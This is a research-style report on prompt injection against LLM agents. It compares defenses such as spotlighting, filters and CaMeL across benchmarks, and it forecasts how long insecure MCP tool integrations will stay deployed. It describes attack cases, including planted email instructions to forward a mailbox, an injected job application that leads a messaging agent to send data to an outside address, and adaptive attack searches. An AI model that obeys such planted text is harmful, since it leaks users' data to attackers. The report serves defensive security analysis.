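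When a model summarizes an email, any token in the email can affect the output, and some must, or the summary would be useless. Developers insert markers to show where the user's turn begins or a document ends, and they train the model to favor instructions in some positions over others. But training produces only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it implies that they have the same kind of fix. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The post describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into misusing them. Developers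 can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fix an LLM in this way, so they should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and avoid LLMs where they can't accept the remaining risk. The post recommends a rule from an online discussion that when an LLM processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

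According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL, and became rare after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. "Rare" overstates the decline, given the new flaws that Anthropic's models found in 2026. Still, developers of AI assistants lack a remedy like the one developers had in 2010, which they could apply to every query that needed it.

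Some researchers at AI companies are also doubtful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of Google and IBM, says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defenses both depend on current kinds of language model. This is the researchers' view, not company policy.

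### Training the model and filtering its input

Some defenses are meant to make the model ignore injected instructions. Developers can mark outside text so that it stands out (spotlighting), repeat the user's request after it (prompt sandwiching), train the model on examples of attacks, or screen the text with a second model. These methods are fairly easy to add and do not restrict which tasks the assistant may attempt.

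They have done very well on fixed tests. The best known, *AgentDojo* (2024), simulates settings such as an office and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, in which the agent comes across a planted instruction while doing a task. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. But AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, so a defense can score well by recognizing their wording.

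Real attackers can change their wording when an attempt fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and the rest to stop prompt injection. In one method, a language model proposed variations of an attack, and software kept the most successful ones to vary again. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

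These attackers had large computing budgets and sometimes saw a filter's confidence score. The automated attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a small number of attempts and learned only whether each one had succeeded.

| Defense | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
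| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini |

Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

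All 12 defenses relied on prompts, training, filters or hidden test signals, so these results don't apply to designs that restrict what the agent can do. Ma and colleagues tested some of those designs too. With GPT-4o-mini, five defenses stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call.

### Planning before reading

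The other family of defenses is built on the assumption that an attacker can fool the model, and it limits what happens next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns for building agents this way.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What remains possible, or what the user loses |
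|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can do only what its developers foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads outside data | An attacker can alter the content of an email that the user asked for |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself wrongly classified |
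| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | The reading model can return false information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | An attacker can still alter the data |
| Context minimization | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | It mainly stops attacks that are in the prompt itself |

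CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual LLM pattern with a program. A privileged model writes the program, a quarantined model reads untrusted text, and ordinary software runs the program and enforces the rules (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Add the meeting from Anna's email to my calendar, and send the agenda to the colleague she names." The agenda is a file that only the user's team may read.

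1. **Plan.** The privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the meeting's title, date and hour, creates the calendar entry, extracts the colleague's address, and sends the agenda there.
2. **Read.** The software fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model. That model has no tools and must return each item in a specified form, such as a date or an email address.
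3. **Track.** The software labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The date and the address both have Anna's email as their source, and the agenda's label lists the team.
4. **Check.** Before each tool call, the software applies a rule that the developer wrote. One rule allows calendar entries that only the user can see. Another allows the assistant to send a file only to people who may already read it.

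Suppose an attacker has planted a line in the email telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The program has no step for forwarding the mailbox, and the privileged model never reads the line, so it can't add one. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can return only a title, a date, an hour and an address. If it returns the stranger's address, the software refuses to send the agenda, but no rule catches a wrong date, and the user then misses the meeting.

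CaMeL thus does for the assistant roughly what a parameterized query does for a database:

result = run(plan(request), email)

CaMeL also shares the limits of parameterized queries. A parameterized query can't detect that a customer has given a false name, and it can't take a column name as a parameter, which is how the flaw in DHIS2 arose. CaMeL likewise accepts values from an email but not new steps.

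This restriction makes the assistant less useful even when nobody is attacking it. If Anna names a new contractor who isn't on the team's list yet, the software blocks a legitimate message or needs the user to approve it. If the user writes "Do what Anna asks in her email", the privileged model can't write a useful program, because its input doesn't include her request.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, offers a compromise for such requests. If an email lists ten things to do, the study's agent can ask the user to endorse the email once and then carry out all ten, instead of asking the user to approve each action. But a user who endorses an email also endorses any hidden instruction in it.

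### What the restrictions cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to limit an email assistant only slightly, because untrusted text should rarely determine which actions it takes. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that many real tasks do not fit this description. A shopping agent may learn only at the checkout that it must log in, and then that it needs a code from the user's mailbox. They count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way.

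They therefore built a test of 60 tasks, all of which require such changes and include helpful third-party instructions that a good agent should follow. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Defense | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
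| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can revise the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack and completed no tasks, and it did the same with the three other models in the main comparison. The result is extreme partly because every task was a kind CaMeL can't handle. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out the most obvious way around a refusal. Real work probably falls between AgentDojo, where almost every plan can be fixed in advance, and AgentDyn, where none can. Ma and colleagues think people usually leave some details to the agent. They also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to whatever the content said, so the requests that CaMeL can't plan for are also the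 most dangerous for an ordinary agent.

Other tests found smaller losses. Kolluri and colleagues say designs that track data this way complete up to 30 percent fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent. They consider the comparison unfair, because the unprotected agent would need a person to approve its risky actions to be equally safe.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a benchmark in which one agent delegates industrial tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The drop may therefore shrink as models improve. However, the researchers ran CaMeL without rules on what each tool may do with the data, so these figures exclude tasks that would fail because such rules blocked an action.

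The losses are larger when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also steer it into the wrong branch, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

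### Where the guarantees fail

An assistant made of several agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applications, then asked such an assistant to send a colleague a summary of the applications. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as the user's words. As a result, the messaging agent also sent the data to an outside address.

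The proposed remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and keep the labels attached to the data. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the remedy.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, list more mundane problems. CaMeL trusts the user's message, which may contain text that the user copied from a malicious site. Somebody has to write and maintain rules for each tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program repeats a harmless request once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

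### Could better models make the problem small enough?

Companies let human assistants read email even though assistants can be fooled. If models became hard enough to mislead, companies might accept the remaining losses as they accept some card fraud. The tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues give this argument some support. The table shows their results without CaMeL, from 949 attacks on each model.

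| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks and resisted every attack. But the weakest model also resisted almost all of them, probably in part because it often could not carry out tasks of any kind. The attacks were the fixed ones from AgentDojo, and Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models on attacks of this type. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating zero successful attacks as evidence of general robustness. They cite a large test with adaptive attackers in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model.

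OpenAI's own figures for a newer model also show some attacks succeeding. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports secondhand that OpenAI announced in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks but 97.13 percent of those hidden in outside content. An email attacker who fails can easily try again. If each attempt had a 2.87 percent chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts and a 95 percent chance after 103. In practice the attempts would not be independent. Poor ones might all fail, while an attacker who found one that worked could send it to everybody who used the same model. A trick that fools one human assistant works less reliably on another.

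More training may not make agents secure. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times, so its size is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it.

How low the failure rate must be depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Many users would accept an occasional false calendar entry, but a bank could not accept the same rate for payments. Better models will therefore probably be enough for low-risk assistants first. For an assistant that can move money or read confidential files, the evidence so far favors limits that still hold when the model is fooled.

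### A replacement standard or partial controls?

The results for CaMeL and similar designs come from benchmarks, which are weak evidence about everyday use. In early 2026, Li and colleagues concluded that almost none of the published defenses were ready to deploy. The best-documented safeguard in actual products is the simpler one of having a person confirm consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot all rely on this. In one version of Copilot, the agent can read without approval but needs it for other tool calls.

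Human confirmation is a weak control if people have to give it often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in an outgoing email. Structural designs could help by asking only about actions that break a rule. Kolluri and colleagues found that basic tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Companies would then gain convenience as well as security, which could speed up adoption, as AT&T also replaced its tones mainly for commercial reasons.

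These designs are partial controls. They come close to a full replacement only for narrow, predictable tasks, and even there an attacker can falsify the data.

| Integration | Is a replacement available? | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server without credentials | Yes: OAuth with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens | March 2025 in MCP |
| Assistant whose steps the developer or model can fix in advance | Largely: fixed plans, tracked data and rules for each tool | 2025, as published designs |
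| Assistant that takes its next step from what it reads | No: only training, filters, narrow permissions and human approval | No date yet |

A company that builds an assistant can adopt a fixed plan without waiting for others, although it may first have to document what each tool returns. In the threshold model's terms, it gets most of the benefit by adopting alone, as adopters of SSH did. But when one company's agent passes work to another's, both companies must keep instructions apart from data and preserve the labels. An agent that accepts unlabeled requests from older agents reintroduces the vulnerability.

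## How long are insecure LLM tool integrations likely to stay deployed?

Tool servers that require no credentials will probably make up less than a tenth of remote tool servers by about 2032. Weak designs kept for compatibility will probably take until about 2036 to become that rare, and agents that outsiders can steer with planted text will probably take until about 2037. These dates and the others in the table are this report's own judgments as of December 2026. The table gives each date as a median with an 80 percent interval in brackets, so about one milestone in five should fall outside its interval.

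| Pattern | Old form refused by default | Fewer than 10% of deployments affected | Last known use (loose estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open servers | 2029 (2027–2037) | 2032 (2029–2044) | After 2040 |
| B: weak designs kept for compatibility | 2031 (2028–2042) | 2036 (2030–2052) | After 2045 |
| C: agents that read outsiders' text, hold private data and can act | 2032 (2028–after 2050) | 2037 (2030–after 2060) | After 2050 |

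Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people with confident opinions about AI usually state them too vaguely for anyone to refute. A forecast with a date can be refuted, but only if it is clear what the date refers to.

### What counts as a deployment

For pattern A, a deployment is a remote tool server that anyone on the internet can reach. It is affected if strangers can use its tools without credentials. Zhou and colleagues put the affected share at 41 percent in May 2026. In December, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported 53 percent of 8,774 remote servers. The samples differ, so the higher figure is not evidence that the share rose.

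Among servers that check who is calling, Pattern B affects those that accept a fixed key or the old method by which clients register themselves. Zhou and colleagues found 2,312 servers with fixed tokens or keys and 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 of which advertised the old registration method. The two affected groups make up 72 percent of the 4,740 servers with any authentication. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because some fixed keys are narrow in scope or expire soon.

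An agent in pattern C counts as affected if outside text can trigger harmful actions. Preventing this requires either software that limits what the agent may do or a model that reliably resists such text. Asking the user for approval is not enough, because tired users approve unsafe actions. By this definition, nearly all pattern C agents are affected today, although nobody has counted them.

The old form counts as refused by default when the main software kits, hosting platforms or assistants reject it unless someone deliberately allows it. If another protocol replaces MCP and keeps the same weakness, its deployments count too.

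### A starting estimate from the older cases

Of the ten earlier cases, browsers came to refuse only SSL 3.0 and SHA-1 certificates completely, and a few browser makers controlled both. Those two were among five that fell below a tenth of use. The others were unencrypted page loads, which took about 25 years, open MongoDB databases, and telephone tones, for which the date is unrecorded. If insecure tool integrations were typical of all ten cases, the median date for falling below a tenth would be around 2050.

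However, some cases are much closer matches than others. Open servers resemble open databases, which became rare within nine years of the mass attacks of 2017. Pattern B is more like SHA-1, which a few gatekeepers refused 12 years after the first warning, even though many sites still needed it. Pattern C has the same mechanism as telephone tones, whose replacement took 15 years to enter service. These matches justify earlier dates than 2050, but each is based on only one case.

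### What Gott's rule predicts

There is also a way to forecast from MCP's age alone. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in New Scientist that if nothing is special about the present moment, the time something has already lasted indicates how much longer it will last. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott was 95 percent certain that it would survive for at least another 5,100 years. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007), which is critical of the rule, gives its general form. The probability that something's future will be between *a* and *b* times as long as its past is

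1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1)

If *a* is 1/3 and *b* is 3, the probability is 3/4 − 1/4, or 50 percent. MCP is two years old, so the rule gives a 50 percent chance that it will last between eight months and six years more, ending between August 2027 and late 2032. The 80 percent interval is from just under three months to 18 years more.

This is weak evidence. *Predicting future duration from present age*, a 2008 critique, explains that the rule holds for a large collection of things that an observer encounters at random moments without knowing their ages. An observer who knows a thing's age should start from how long such things usually last and rule out only the durations shorter than that age. For tool integrations, this means starting from how long the older insecure patterns lasted.

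The result also depends on the start date. Counting from September 2022, when prompt injection got its name, gives 1.4 to 12.8 more years. In 1971, two years after Telnet's first specification, the rule would have given even odds that Telnet would end between 1972 and 1977, but Telnet lasted longer. One miss does not refute a 50 percent interval, but it shows that a technology's early age can be a poor guide to how long it will last.

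Finally, the rule is about when MCP will disappear, not when its security flaws will. MCP could disappear in 2029 and its successor could have the same flaws, or MCP could last forty years and become secure within the first five.

### A fast majority and a slow remainder

Half-lives are more useful, provided that the forecast does not assume the same one for every owner. Suppose that 80 percent of insecure installations have a half-life of one year, about as short as that of unencrypted page loads. The other 20 percent have a half-life of six years, at the slow end of the range for exposed Telnet. If nobody adds new ones, the share left after *t* years is

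0.8 × 2^(−t) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/6)

| Years | Left from the fast group | Left from the slow group | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 17.8% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 6.4% |

About 14 percent remain after five years and 6 percent after ten. The share falls below 10 percent after 6.7 years, but a projection based only on the first year's decline would put this at 4.2 years.

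Real servers can divide even more sharply into short-lived and long-lived ones. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine that has no built-in authentication. They found 152,137 addresses. More than a quarter appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five days, but 10.3 percent appeared on at least 90. Because a server can change its address, the servers probably lasted longer than these figures suggest.

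Among the MCP servers that Padilla tracked in July 2026, those rated critical disappeared less often. Only 9 of the 41, or 22 percent, were gone three days later, about half the overall rate. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense if people keep the servers they use and discard their experiments.

### Why stopping new insecure servers matters as much as removing old ones

The calculation above assumes that nobody installs another insecure server. Suppose instead that developers add 10,000 a year and that the half-life is two years. The total grows until removals equal additions, at

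10,000 × 2 / ln 2 ≈ 29,000

Halving either the number of new servers or the half-life would reduce this total to about 14,400. Faster removal alone could never bring the total to zero, but if developers stopped adding insecure servers altogether, it would fall below a tenth of its peak in 6.6 years.

A high rate of removal can hide this problem, as scans for Ollama show. The number of addresses online rose from 10,473 to 16,059 over the year, even though an average of 761 disappeared from the scans each day. An average of 775 appeared each day, some of them returning after an absence.

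The same reasoning applies to shares. If secure and insecure servers last equally long, the insecure share of all servers eventually matches the insecure share of new ones. Pattern A will therefore stay above 10 percent as long as more than about 10 percent of new servers are open, however quickly owners close the old ones.

### What should make the change faster

A few companies can change much of the system at once. Wang and colleagues cite research on QUIC, a protocol for carrying web traffic, which found that large operators changed their settings almost simultaneously, while people who managed their own servers took years. An AI company can update a hosted assistant for all its users in a day, and it can refuse to connect to servers that lack a protection. Desktop applications that update themselves are nearly as easy to change.

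MCP's maintainers can also remove a feature quickly when little depends on it. They added a way to send several requests in one message in March 2025 and removed it in June, according to Model Context Protocol's *2596 spec feature lifecycle and deprecation*.

Tool servers also tend to be short-lived. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested remote servers from 1,869 projects every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7 percent in the first week to 52.0 percent in the twelfth, a decline equivalent to a half-life of about five months. Many failures came from compatibility problems, so some of these servers may have worked again after repairs.

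Rapid server turnover can improve security even if owners repair nothing. After Ollama's developers fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the share of servers running older versions fell from 61 to 41 percent in two months because old servers disappeared and most new ones ran newer software. Xu and colleagues followed five flaws and found that at most 2.9 percent of the affected addresses moved to a fixed version while they stayed online.

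Turnover helps only if the new copies are safer. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after the fix was available but ran a version without it. When people install Ollama directly, it accepts connections only from its own machine by default. Its official ready-made package for servers opens it to the network in the usual setup, so the safe default does little for people who install it that way.

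### What should make it slower

Many tool servers have no active owner. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as abandoned or of low value. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX Security later examined 15,465 servers listed in public directories and found that no directory vetted them and some pointed to expired domains. A stranger can register an expired domain and receive whatever assistants still send there.

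Inside companies, servers often stay deployed because nobody has the job of shutting them down. A contributor to the blog of the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, calls the lack of a process for retiring servers the most common failure in organizations that have run MCP for some time.

Compatibility promises also delay the removal of old features. Some large users of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) called indefinite support for old revisions "corrosive tech debt", but the policy that followed lets software development kits (SDKs) keep a removed feature for as long as they support a revision that includes it. The MCP project has no shared data on which features people still use, and developers who neither use the official SDKs nor read the changelogs may get no warning before a removal.

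AI applications have been slow to change too. Wang and colleagues report that in August 2025, five months after MCP introduced a new way to connect to remote servers, only 95 of 341 clients supported it. They also cite a study of 51 Python applications. About eight years after the release of Python 3, which was incompatible with Python 2, 49 of them still worked with Python 2. Supporting both versions was the safe choice for each developer, as supporting both connection methods is now for the owners of MCP servers.

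### Building the forecast for each pattern

**Pattern A.** Elasticsearch began to require passwords by default about five years after the mass attacks on open databases, and MongoDB still does not. If MCP takes five to ten years from March 2025, when it gained an authorization framework, its default will change between 2030 and 2035. The median estimate is slightly earlier, 2029, because a few official SDKs and hosting platforms could make the change for most new servers, and because European security requirements take effect in December 2027.

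The share then has to fall from 41 percent to 10 percent. If the total number of servers stays constant and nobody adds open ones, the mixed-population formula gives a fall lasting three years, until 2032. Starting from 53 percent instead adds nine months. Growth in secure servers would speed up the fall, while developers switching off the new default would slow it. The median estimate is based on the assumption that these effects roughly cancel.

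**Pattern B.** The median estimate for refusal is 2031. The old registration method cannot leave the MCP specification before July 2027, and older revisions have no retirement date. Fixed keys also work with almost any software, which makes them hard to give up. The SHA-1 precedent would put refusal near 2038, but it should come sooner because far fewer parties have to agree and a few AI applications account for much of the use.

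The share then takes five years to fall from 72 percent to 10 percent, which gives 2036. Early data on MCP's newest revision roughly fit the speed assumed for the fast group. Wang and colleagues saw servers add the new form at a monthly rate equivalent to a half-life of 10 to 26 months. But all of those servers also kept the old form, and pattern B ends only when servers drop it.

**Pattern C.** Agents that choose their next step from what they read have no replacement design yet, so this forecast must also estimate when one will arrive. If it takes fifteen years from 2022, as it did for telephone tones, it will arrive in 2037. A median of 2030 for a broadly usable defense seems reasonable, because designs that work for predictable tasks already exist, many more researchers are working on the problem, and models are becoming harder to fool. That date is the least certain number in the forecast.

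If the leading assistants take two more years to make the defense standard, that brings the date to 2032. If nearly every agent is affected at that point, the formula adds 6.7 years, which gives late 2038. The median is slightly earlier, at 2037, because AI companies can replace the model behind a hosted assistant without any action from its users. Neither interval has a fixed upper end, since there may never be a general defense. In that case companies could still end the pattern by restricting what agents do, but this would make agents much less useful.

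### Which assumptions move the dates most?

The table shows how many years each pattern takes to fall below 10 percent after the old form is refused by default. Each row keeps the original assumptions except for the change described. Pattern C's figures leave out the adjustment for hosted models.

| Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 20% slow; half-lives of 1 and 6 years | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
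| Fast group's half-life is six months | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Fast group's half-life is two years | 5.2 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Slow group's half-life is 12 years | 3.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| Slow group is 40% of the total | 5.0 | 9.2 | 12.0 |

Doubling the size of the slow group lengthens patterns B and C by more than four years each, while halving the fast group's half-life shortens them by a year and a half at most. The slow group's size is also hard to measure, because scans and surveys cover neglected servers and private networks least well.

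The date of refusal matters just as much, because each year of delay postpones the later milestone by about a year. For pattern C, the replacement date has the same effect but is much less certain. Moving it from 2030 to 2040 would move the median for the last 10 percent from 2037 to 2047.

The date when pattern A falls below 10 percent could depend more on how "affected" is defined than on which half-life is used. Wiz found that 10 percent of exposed servers were connected to sensitive systems. If the same proportion applies to the 41 percent of remote servers that are open, only about 4 percent of remote servers are both open and connected to sensitive systems, and pattern A has already passed the milestone by that definition. If "affected" instead means any open server, and more than 10 percent of servers deliberately offer public information without a login, the share will never fall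 below 10 percent, although most of the danger may be gone.

### How other forecasts compare

The closest published forecast with dates concerns pattern C. On a play-money forecasting site, users bet on one of Carlini's questions, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*. Users are predicting when a leading AI system with downloadable weights will reliably resist both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). The system must be about as secure as Linux or the Chrome browser is today, which attackers can break into, but only with difficulty.

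| Deadline | Probability in the play-money market |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 51% |
| 1 January 2028 | 57% |
| 1 January 2029 | 76% |
| 1 January 2030 | 83% |

These prices, which date from before 2026, put the median around the end of this year, more than three years before the 2030 assumed here for a broadly usable defense. That estimate now looks too early, because adaptive attackers still succeed against leading models. It was never strong evidence, because the market had only seven traders. The prices are also erratic. They imply that, if no such system exists at the start of a given year, the chance of one appearing during that year is 37 percent for 2026, 12 percent for 2027 and 44 percent for 2028. Nothing obvious about the technology would explain the dip in 2027.

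Even a correct market price would cover a narrower question than how long insecure integrations will stay deployed. A robust model could exist for years before most companies used it, and software around a model can limit an attack even if the model itself is not robust.

Security researchers such as David C, who thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, tend to be more pessimistic but give no dates. In June 2026, Willison quoted researchers who expect defense to "remain a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to tell reliably whose words they are reading. They had found that a change people would barely notice could completely alter the role a model assigned to a piece of text. The range for pattern C has a long upper tail because of these views, and an early lower end because the traders may be nearly right.

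### Does rapid AI progress make old timelines irrelevant?

In the older cases, people had to make most of the changes by hand. AI can now rewrite software, test it and find its flaws, and it may help invent the missing defense against prompt injection. A forecast based on telephone exchanges and Telnet could therefore greatly overestimate how long insecure LLM tool integrations will stay deployed.

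Part of this objection is right. If AI halved both half-lives in the formula, the years between refusal and the 10 percent milestone would also halve, to 1.5 for pattern A, 2.5 for B and 3.3 for C. This is why the intervals begin as early as 2029 and 2030.

But writing code caused only part of the delay in the older cases. Owners also had to notice the problem, care about it and risk breaking something that worked. Ollama's users are among the people most likely to have AI coding tools, and upgrading Ollama is easy, yet almost none of the exposed servers received a fix between February 2025 and February 2026. Wang and colleagues cite a study of open-source programs that depend on hosted language models, in which most of the observed migrations came after the provider had retired the old model and requests to it were already failing.

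AI also makes it easier to create new tool servers, and MCP's official registry is already growing quickly. If AI doubles the rate at which people create insecure servers and halves their half-life, the long-run number of them stays the same. AI progress would shorten the timelines much more if coding assistants added authentication to every server they wrote, because fewer new servers would be insecure.

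AI also helps attackers, who could use automated searches to find and exploit open servers within minutes of their appearance. These attacks would do a lot of damage, but they might also persuade owners and platforms to act, as the database attacks did in 2017. The older cases are still the best starting point because they show how owners respond to cost and pressure. AI progress is a good reason to allow for much earlier dates, but the evidence so far does not justify using them as the medians.

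### Signs that would change the estimates

| Pattern | Would bring the dates forward | Would push the dates back |
|---|---|---|
| A | Official kits refuse anonymous remote callers by default before 2028; directories stop listing open servers | A scan in 2028 that repeats Zhou and colleagues' method still finds about 40 percent open; developers routinely switch the new default off |
| B | The first MCP revision after July 2027 removes the old registration method; leading AI applications announce when they will refuse old revisions | The method is still in the specification in 2029; official kits promise to support old revisions indefinitely |
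| C | A defense withstands a year of adaptive attacks by outside researchers and still lets agents finish most ordinary tasks | AI companies let agents do more without approval while these attacks still succeed; agents from different companies exchange requests without labeling outside text |

Any one of these signs would justify moving a pattern's medians by about two years. The sign that pattern C will end earlier would justify a larger change, because it would settle the most uncertain date in the forecast.

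Wang and colleagues plan to retest their 1,000 servers around 24 December 2026. Pattern B may end sooner than expected if servers have started to drop the old form, but the forecast should stay the same if they are still adding the new form beside it. The Model Context Protocol project deprecated its first method of connecting to remote servers in March 2025. If that method is still in the specification at the end of 2027, the maintainers are unlikely to remove more widely used features on schedule.

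A falling number of exposed servers would be a less reliable sign, because companies may have moved them to private networks. A shorter estimate for pattern A would be justified only if the share of open servers among newly created ones also fell.
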